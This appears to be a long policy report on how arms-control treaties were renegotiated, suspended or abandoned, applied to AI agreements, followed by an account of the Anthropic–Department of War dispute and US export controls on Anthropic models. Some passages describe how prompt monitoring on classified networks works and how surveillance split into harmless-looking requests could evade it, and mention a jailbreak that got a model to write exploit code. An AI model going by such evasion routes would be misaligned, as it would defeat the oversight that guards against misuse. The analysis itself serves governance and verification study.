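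A state invoking Article 60 must also follow the Article 65 procedure described earlier. It must give three months' notice and, if another party objects, twelve months must pass before UN conciliation can start. The parties then have about four months to appoint five conciliators, who have a year to report. If every step took the full time, the process would last about 31 months (3 + 12 + 4 + 12), and the report would not be binding. An AI agreement would need its own, much faster procedure, which Article 60 permits.

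Acting before the other side has clearly broken its promise is also risky. In the Danube dams case, Hungary gave notice in May 1992 that it was ending the treaty, partly because Czechoslovakia was on its own building works to divert the river. The International Court of Justice held that the breach came only when Czechoslovakia diverted the water that October, so Hungary had acted too early. A government that suspended a training cap because its rival was building a suspicious cluster could lose its case for the same reason. The agreement could prevent this by counting an unreported cluster as a breach even before anyone trains a model on it.

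Suspending one obligation preserves more of the agreement than withdrawing from it. During a suspension, Article 72 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the parties to avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption. Training a forbidden model during that time and publishing its weights would be hard to reconcile with this duty. Suspension makes sense if the other side might return to compliance. A state that no longer wants the limit, even if everyone obeys it, has more reason to withdraw.

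### Two exits without an accusation

Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 because it objected to the terms, which allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Tokyo wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels", and he accused no one of a breach.

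Japan gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty on 29 December 1934, and the withdrawal took effect on 31 December 1936, according to UK Parliament's treaty record. The notice itself, printed in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), a German record of treaties, gives the same end date. These records contradict the R Street Institute's account that Japan withdrew in 1934 and began unrestricted construction. Japan gave notice two days before the deadline. According to the treaty text from the National Library of New Zealand, a notice sent after 31 December 1934 would have kept the limits in force beyond 1936.

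The American response was mild. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, expressed regret but acknowledged that any nation has the right not to renew a treaty. The treaty also required all parties to meet within a year of a notice, according to another page from the National Library of New Zealand. They met in London in December 1935, but Japan insisted on equality and walked out in January. The other three powers signed a looser treaty in 1936 that required them to tell each other about new ships before building them.

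Some rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships also survived, because the part of a 1930 treaty that contained them had no end date. The rules had little effect in the Second World War. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says states found such limits impractical once they fought with submarines.

The United States also left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty without accusing Russia of a breach. The 1972 treaty barred each side from defending its whole territory against long-range missiles. Bill Clinton's administration asked Russia to amend it to allow a limited defence against countries such as North Korea, but Russia refused. George W. Bush gave six months' notice on 13 December 2001, citing the threat of attack by other states and terrorists, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

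Vladimir Putin called the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said it didn't threaten Russia's security. In May 2002, during the notice period, he and Bush signed a separate treaty to cut deployed nuclear warheads. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 arms treaty that had never entered into force.

### A radar and a missile

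The ABM Treaty had earlier survived a real breach. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty permitted new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. Soviet officials said it was for tracking satellites, which the treaty allowed. The United States raised the matter in the consultative commission and published its accusation but kept observing the treaty. In 1987 Soviet officials let American congressmen visit the unfinished building. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and his government then demolished the radar.

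The dispute over the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended badly. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and its inspections ended in 2001 as planned. American officials privately accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile in 2013 and made the charge public in 2014. They withheld many details to protect their sources and did not publicly identify the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017. Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, below the banned range.

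American intelligence later said that Russia had allegedly hidden the breach by testing the missile in two ways. Russia fired it beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles not intended for use on land, and over a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Each test could look lawful by itself, but together they showed that the missile was mobile and had a forbidden range. A developer could similarly split prohibited AI work between sites so that each site's report looked acceptable.

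The treaty's Special Verification Commission met in 2016 and 2017 without a result. In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. Russian officials showed foreign attachés the missile's container and launcher in January 2019, but a stationary display couldn't reveal the missile's range, and the American attachés didn't attend. On 2 February the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its obligations in response.

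The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. Putin offered a moratorium under which Russia would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did. NATO governments dismissed the offer because they believed that Russia had already deployed one, the 9M729. In 2020 Putin also proposed mutual inspections, but the two sides never agreed on them, and Russia declared the moratorium over in August 2025.

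### New START after the inspections stopped

New START shows how long a numerical limit can last without the checks designed to verify it. The treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In February 2021, two days before it would have expired, the United States and Russia extended it for five years, the only extension it allowed.

The United States and Russia halted inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), though Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) dates the end of Russian inspections to 2023. Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, saying Russia couldn't admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. But he stayed in the treaty and promised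 to respect its caps. Russia also said it would keep announcing its missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

Washington called Russia's suspension legally invalid and took countermeasures. It withheld its twice-yearly data in March 2023, then most of its notifications in June, and said it would reverse both steps if Russia complied. It still kept to the treaty's limits. The State Department later said Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times, but it couldn't be sure without inspections.

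The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did too, but Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) describes an Axios report of a possible informal deal to observe the limits for at least six months. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov responded that any extension would have to be formal.

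By late September, Peskov was saying talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. The Shenzhen declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin set out no steps towards new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It also set no timetable for the promised dialogue on nuclear risks, and Putin said it would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

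There was one small opening. The Arms Control Association points out that Xi did not repeat the usual Chinese demand that Washington and Moscow make deep cuts before China joins arms control talks. Trump told Fox News that Chinese officials had asked him to cut 2,000 weapons in return for China stopping its build-up, which he called "a hard thing".

### North Korea's interrupted notice

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to escape an inspection. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) analysed samples that suggested the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency's board saw American satellite pictures of two suspected waste sites, and the agency demanded access. North Korea gave the required three months' notice on 12 March, then suspended it on 11 June, a day before the withdrawal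 would have taken effect. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors.

The deal broke down in late 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, claiming that it had already served all but one day of the notice period a decade earlier. Article 68 of the FCDO text lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect but doesn't mention pausing one. If the 1993 suspension counted as a revocation, North Korea had to give another three months' notice.

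Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as legitimate. In practice, the NPT's members have avoided ruling on it, and the officials chairing their meetings have held on to North Korea's nameplate. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. An AI treaty should state that a notice of withdrawal expires if the state retracts or suspends it, and that a new notice restarts the full notice period.

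### The Iran deal and its snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers was a political commitment, although the UN Security Council endorsed it in a resolution. Iran accepted far-reaching inspections and limits on uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal's complaints procedure was quick by diplomatic standards. A joint commission had 15 days to settle a complaint, and foreign ministers had another 15. An advisory board could review the complaint at the same time, and the commission then had five days to consider the board's opinion. If the complaint was still unresolved after those 35 days, the complaining state could stop performing its own commitments or notify the Security Council.

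That notification started the process known as snapback. The Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the old UN sanctions lifted. If it didn't, they returned automatically. Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, but none could use its veto to prevent their return.

The procedure did not protect Iran from an American exit, and the deal had no notice period for leaving. Trump withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018, though the IAEA had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He wanted restrictions that wouldn't expire and limits on Iran's missiles. Iran waited a year, then began exceeding the deal's limits in announced steps. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, above the agreed 3.67 per cent.

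The United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020. Most members of the Security Council replied that it had given up this right by leaving the nuclear deal. Britain, France and Germany, which were still in the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China called the move void.

The snapback restored sanctions on Iran without restoring inspectors' access. After American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, Iran restricted cooperation with the IAEA. By November 2026 the agency had access only to the Bushehr power plant and couldn't verify Iran's nuclear material, according to Outlook India's *Iran Reaffirms NPT Commitment As Hardliners Push For Nuclear Bomb*. The Iranian government said it remained committed to the NPT, but one member of parliament argued that if Iran changed its policy, it should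 build a bomb first and leave the treaty afterwards.

### Why some limits lasted

| Agreement | Change sought | Notice | Evidence shown | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Japan wanted naval equality | 29 December 1934, effective 31 December 1936 | None, as Japan alleged no breach | Submarine rules and a looser treaty without Japan |
| ABM Treaty | The US wanted a national missile defence | 13 December 2001, effective 13 June 2002 | Missile threats from other countries; no alleged Russian breach | A separate treaty on warheads |
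| INF Treaty | The US wanted Russia to give up the 9M729 | 2 February 2019, effective 2 August 2019 | American intelligence, much of it secret; a Russian display | An unverified Russian moratorium until August 2025 |
| New START | Russia wanted no US inspections; the US later wanted China included | Russian suspension on 21 February 2023; expiry on 5 February 2026 | Nobody disputed that inspections and data had stopped | The caps until expiry; launch notices |
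| NPT (North Korea) | North Korea wanted to avoid an inspection | 12 March 1993, suspended 11 June; again on 10 January 2003 | Plutonium samples and satellite pictures | The treaty among its other members |
| Iran nuclear deal | The US wanted longer and wider limits; the Europeans wanted Iran to comply again | US exit on 8 May 2018 with no notice period; snapback notice on 28 August 2025 | IAEA reports, which supported Iran in 2018 and counted against it later | Iran's NPT membership, with very little inspection |

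Stricter verification did not always make agreements last longer. The ABM Treaty lasted almost 30 years without regular on-site inspections, though satellites could see the large radars it restricted. The Iran deal had some of the most intrusive inspections ever agreed, but the United States left within three years. Verification was more useful for judging disputes than for preventing them. Because the IAEA had reported that Iran was complying, few governments accepted the American case for withdrawing in 2018.

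Limits are more likely to last when they serve both sides' interests. In the naval, ABM and Iran cases, a government left because it no longer liked the bargain, even though it could not point to a breach by the other side. CNAS ranks a weapon's military value as the most important influence on whether states want to limit it, and sees fear of retaliation as the main restraint in war. That helps explain why the New START caps outlived the inspections, since either side could have responded to added warheads by adding its own.

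The weakness of this explanation is that almost any exit can be taken afterwards as evidence that interests had shifted. Ronald Reagan strongly favoured missile defences and had evidence of a Soviet breach at Krasnoyarsk, yet he stayed in the ABM Treaty, which a simple reading of American interests would not have predicted.

A workable forum seems to help mostly with disputes that both sides want to settle. It can stop a misunderstanding from ending an agreement they both still value, but it can't make them value the agreement. The consultative commission dealt with silo shelters and late dismantling, but it couldn't make Soviet leaders admit what the Krasnoyarsk radar was. New START's commission could do nothing after Russia postponed its meeting in November 2022.

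### What carries over to AI

The automatic meeting after Japan's notice is worth copying, with a deadline of perhaps two weeks instead of a year. When Russia suspended New START, the United States withheld similar information but left the caps in place, which is also worth copying. Daley proposes that states agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, such as tougher inspections or suspending access to each other's markets.

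A snapback clause could protect a revised limit by restoring the original one after a complaint. Suppose two states raise a training cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Either could file a complaint, and the cap would return to 10²⁴ after 30 days unless both agreed to keep the higher figure. A state that cheated couldn't block this. A state could also use the procedure just to end a revision it regretted, but the original limit would still apply.

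The timetables for resolving disputes under past arms agreements are too slow for AI. The Iran deal's limits were meant to keep Iran at least a year from producing enough material for one bomb, which left time for a 65-day dispute process (35 days of complaints and 30 at the Council). The 29-day training run on 1,000 chips described earlier would finish before the complaint stage ended. The Krasnoyarsk and INF disputes each lasted about six years. If training efficiency tripled every year, as in the earlier example, the same amount of computing would achieve 729 times as much at the end of such a dispute as at the start.

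A complaint under an AI agreement would therefore need to stop the suspected work while inspectors investigate. The agreement could require an answer within a day, an inspection within a week and a pause at the site until the inspection ends. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, pausing 1,000 chips for a week would cost $336,000, which the accuser could pay if the complaint proved unfounded. Pausing 100,000 chips would cost $33.6 million, so the agreement would also need to limit how many complaints a state could file.

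Undoing a breach is even harder. Anyone could see that the Krasnoyarsk radar was gone, but a state that deletes a forbidden model can't prove that it has deleted every copy, and its researchers will remember how they trained it. Returning to the old cap prevents further violations but leaves the cheater with the model it already trained.

The naval powers dealt with that problem by letting the others build bigger ships too. An AI agreement could similarly allow the injured state one training run of the same size. This would work if the states had agreed to the cap only to stop either from getting ahead. If they had agreed to it because models of that size were dangerous, a matching run would add a second dangerous model.

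## Renegotiating military terms: Anthropic and the US Department of War

The best-documented attempt to renegotiate a limit on military AI took place within one country, the United States. In 2025 the US Department of War asked Anthropic to lift its restrictions on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, and in early 2026 the government tried to cut the company off from all federal and defence business. The lawsuits that followed made public the negotiators' emails, which show much of what each side offered.

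### The terms the department wanted to change

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin describes the terms in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, the usage policy for the department's work allowed it to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

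The department had not treated these two limits as a danger. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. So the limits were the status quo, and the department was asking to loosen them.

The department made the request in September 2025, when it insisted on using Claude for "all lawful uses", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The two sides were then discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI services contract. An exception for Anthropic would then have broken a department-wide rule, which probably left the department's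 negotiator less room to compromise.

### Where the wording failed

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was the negotiator and exchanged emails with Amodei from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the emails became public at the end of June.

Much of the argument was about how little "lawful" ruled out. American agencies can buy location and browsing records from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine them into profiles of millions of people. In the emails Judge Lin quotes, Anthropic argued that AI had changed surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". It also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Michael replied by asking the company to trust the department and its principle of lawful use.

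A promise to follow the law and existing policy would also have left Anthropic's main worry about weapons unresolved, because the department's directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Amodei objected that Claude could not yet do this work reliably, and on 15 January he sent Michael detailed proposals for guardrails based on how the models behave and fail.

An attempt at flexibility seems to have made things worse. According to Michael's later sworn statement, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department could get an exception to one of the two limits by calling the company in real time. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond the usage policy. Still, an exception that only the supplier can grant, at the moment an officer needs it, looks rather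 like a veto. The two sides could have written the exceptions into the contract beforehand, as in the missile defence example.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would name it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence procurement, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the department to use and the second that the department needed it.

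The department then sent revised text. Michael told CBS News that it had offered to acknowledge in writing the laws on surveillance and the existing policies on autonomous weapons. Anthropic replied that the revision included legal wording that would let the department set the safeguards aside at will, and on 26 February Amodei publicly refused. In an internal memo that later leaked, he wrote that near the end the department had been ready to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk. The memo is angry and gives only Anthropic's side. If it is accurate, the remaining disagreement was over a few words covering the use that worried Anthropic most.

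At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave some of them six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter reached the company on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei, apparently with updated contract language, and wrote that "we are very close here".

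### The case for each side

The department's best argument is about who is accountable for military decisions. Voters can remove a president and Congress can outlaw a weapon, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. A supplier might also interpret "mass surveillance" or "autonomous" more broadly during a war than when it signed the contract. If several suppliers each kept their own list of forbidden uses, a commander would have to know which model each system used before giving an order, and an officer with 10 seconds to stop a missile has no time to call anyone to check.

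Anthropic could answer that it was describing its product, as an aircraft maker does when it states a maximum load, and was not claiming command of the military. Amodei accepted that the military makes operational decisions and said the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer argued in court that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs.

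Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. As Claude's developer, it is well placed to judge the technical question of whether Claude can tell a soldier from a farmer. Legislators would normally make the political judgment about whether the law on purchased data is too weak, although a company doesn't need their permission to decline surveillance work.

These positions conflict less than the public argument suggested. A government can choose its suppliers and a supplier can choose what to sell, so the contract could have ended with both sides keeping their principles. Judge Lin accepted that the department was free to pick another vendor, and the courts had to decide whether it could do more than that.

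### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 supply chain law, covers the risk that "any person" will do similar things or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

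On 27 August Judge Lin set aside the designation under Section 3252. She held that the law targets covert acts and hacking, not open insistence on contract terms. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with the company. Anthropic lost its argument that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

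On 25 September a panel of the US Court of Appeals for the DC Circuit upheld the exclusion under Section 4713 by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks "manipulates" the product in the ordinary sense of the word, whatever Anthropic's motive. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin had discussed one such incident in 2025, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial version.

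| | Judge Lin, 27 August | DC Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it beforehand | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Milder measures | No sign that the department considered any | A "clean break" was reasonable |
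| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and would have limited it to deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading could let the government designate any contractor that enforced terms it disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying, which could count as a risk under that reading because it can "deny" access.

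Both statutory rulings can stand because the laws differ. A company can manipulate its own product without being an adversary who subverts it, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile. Both courts knew that the department had kept negotiating after Anthropic went public. The DC Circuit took this as evidence that speech was not the problem. Lin thought the department was trying separately to reach a deal in private and to make an example of the company in public. Neither court reviews the other, so both readings stand for now.

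The combined result is narrower than what Trump and Hegseth announced. The department can remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the DC Circuit's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The limits of the exclusion may be unclear in practice. National Law Review raises the question of whether it covers a contractor's payroll software that uses Claude, and predicts that some firms will drop Anthropic altogether to be safe.

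Anthropic asked the DC Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

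### The terms other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the break with Anthropic. The text OpenAI published allowed "all lawful purposes" but barred the department from using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or policy requires human control. The department's directive requires little, so this restriction forbids less than it seems to.

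The first version also tied surveillance to existing law, and critics objected at once. On 2 March OpenAI published a revision, and Altman admitted that the original deal had been rushed. Under the new text, the department will not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking people with commercially purchased data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate contract modification.

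The department had therefore agreed in about three days to give OpenAI wording on purchased data similar to the wording on which its talks with Anthropic reportedly failed. OpenAI's wording bans *intentional* surveillance, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's other fear, that a model might gather more than its user intended. But the episode suggests that the department could accept a surveillance limit from a supplier it wasn't fighting in public.

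Google signed a classified agreement in April that lets the government use its AI models for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Information. Under the reported terms, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google cannot veto lawful government decisions. Google also reportedly agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard in February, before Anthropic's deadline.

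| Developer | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | How the developer might notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms before the dispute | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare | No direct means |
| OpenAI, as revised in March 2026 | No intentional domestic surveillance | No independent control where law or policy requires a human | Safeguards that it runs itself; cleared staff |
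| Google, as reported | Not without appropriate human oversight | Not without appropriate human oversight | None reported |
| xAI, as reported | Whatever is lawful | Whatever is lawful | None reported |

Limits tied to the law also depend on which version of the law applies. If "lawful" means lawful on the day of use, Congress or the department can loosen the contract without the supplier's consent. OpenAI says its agreement refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so later changes would not loosen it. Some lawyers doubted that the published extracts achieve this.

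### What a supplier can see on a classified network

Judge Lin describes Anthropic's two limits as purely contractual, and the company could not have known whether the department was keeping to them. Once the department or its contractor had installed a Claude model, Anthropic couldn't read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything.

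Anthropic's remaining option was to ask. At some point one of its executives asked one of the department's software suppliers about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later assured the department that the company did not object to that use, but Michael's memo nonetheless listed the question among the reasons for the designation. Between states, a private query is the mildest response to a suspected breach. Here it helped to justify a severe response, so other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask.

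A supplier could instead train the model to refuse prohibited tasks, which would enforce the limits without anyone monitoring use. But the DC Circuit treated such refusals as manipulation, and a supplier that builds them in risks exclusion under Section 4713. If the supplier relies on the contract alone, it can't check whether the department follows the limits. A contract could reduce the risk of exclusion by listing the trained refusals and letting the department test them before it accepts the model. This would add little work because the department already tests each new Claude model before deployment.

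OpenAI's arrangement looks better on this point. The company says that its models run only in the cloud, that it controls the safeguards, and that security-cleared engineers and safety researchers take part. By running the safeguards, OpenAI could see suspicious requests that Anthropic never saw. But the published terms do not establish how much classified traffic its staff can read, and the model's answers may pass into other military software that they never see. A cleared engineer who noticed a breach could not describe it to uncleared managers. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" as "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer. The disputed clause on "minimal refusal rates" in OpenAI's contract papers is another reason for doubt.

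Cleared reviewers from outside both organisations could do more with existing tools. Suppose officers send a million prompts in a month and 100 of them break the surveillance limit. A reviewer who reads 1,000 prompts at random has about a 10 per cent chance of finding one. If the risk scores placed 90 of the 100 among the 10,000 riskiest prompts, a random 1,000 of those would almost certainly include at least one. The reviewer could then tell the supplier only which clause was in dispute, without disclosing any operation. This method would miss surveillance that officers had split into harmless-looking requests or carried out on systems that didn't log prompts.

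### Notice, review and penalties

Three days' notice was too short, and the rush was mostly unnecessary. The department gave itself 180 days from 5 March to remove Claude, so it could have spared two weeks to show Anthropic its evidence first. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a battle, and he repeated this in a sworn statement on 17 March. In his next statement, a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk in future updates. With those two weeks, Anthropic could have corrected the mistake before anyone acted on it.

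The DC Circuit majority thought that earlier notice would not have changed Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA. That may well be true, given how publicly he had committed himself. But such commitments are a reason to require notice before a minister announces a decision, while he can still easily change his mind. Challenges after the announcement were slow. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that Anthropic had received the department's answer to its request for reconsideration by 4 June. The 180 days had ended more than three weeks before the DC Circuit ruled.

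No one independent assessed the dispute before the penalty. The department's regulations for Section 3252 call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating the contract. He wanted a concession from Anthropic, so he was badly placed to judge whether its refusal made it dangerous. The contract apparently provided no neutral expert to rule on what "mass surveillance" meant or whether a given use was covered. Two courts examined the penalty months later, but neither had to decide whether the two limits were wise.

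The penalty was also out of proportion to the contract. Anthropic estimated that, if no court intervened, the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the agreement's $200 million ceiling. When the DC Circuit declined in April to suspend the exclusion, it saw "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The court later pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion. Anthropic could therefore absorb the loss, but a smaller company might not have been able to, and would have known that before it refused.

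A penalty this broad is hard to keep up. In April, White House officials discussed cooperation with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said that the NSA, which is part of the Department of War, had begun using it. The government still wanted to work with the supplier it had called a threat. Ending only the one contract would have been easier to defend and reverse.

### Where the comparison with states fails

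The department is part of the government that makes and enforces the laws Anthropic must follow. That government can change what "lawful" means, classify the evidence of a breach and threaten to compel supply. China cannot do any of these things to the United States in a dispute over an AI limit. But Anthropic could also sue, and a judge suspended most of the measures within 17 days of the complaint. A state that believes its rival has punished it unlawfully has no court that can give it such quick and binding relief.

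Bargaining between states also differs from the department's bargaining with Anthropic. The department could replace Anthropic with OpenAI, Google or xAI, but a state can't replace its rival with a more agreeable one. States can trade limits, whereas Anthropic could refuse to sell but had no restraint of its own to offer in return. In November the administration said publicly that it had agreed with Xi to keep humans involved in military decisions, nine months after it had refused a supplier's ban on fully autonomous weapons. A government may accept a limit from a rival that makes the same promise, even if it would resent that limit from a contractor.

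The secrecy that hindered Anthropic came mainly from classification rules, which the department could relax for cleared reviewers without helping an enemy. Two hostile states would need much stronger protection to use the contract methods suggested here, such as sampling prompts, because the same records could help the other side.

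## Withdrawing and restoring access to models and chips

On 12 June 2026, less than four months after Hegseth's deadline to Anthropic, the US government ordered limits on who could use the company's newest models. The order cut off users in every country, including allies that had no dispute with Washington. American limits on advanced chips have changed about as abruptly and far more often, but in that case China has had something to offer in return for looser limits.

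### A letter on a Friday evening

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse, went on general sale. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only around 50 organisations could use it, mainly to find and repair software flaws, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

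Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the controls through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring a licence before Anthropic provided either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the term excludes permanent US residents but includes companies incorporated abroad. Anthropic engineers in San Francisco on work visas therefore lost access, while colleagues with green cards kept it.

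Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available. The order made no exception for allied governments, although the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped test Fable's safeguards before release.

Lutnick did not explain the danger. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The company later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

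Whether Anthropic had any warning is disputed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* relays an official's claim that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. The administration also says Anthropic did not respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Even if both claims are true, customers had no notice.

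### Whether a prompt is an export

The order had two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence if an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Nobody had previously used these grounds to restrict all foreigners.

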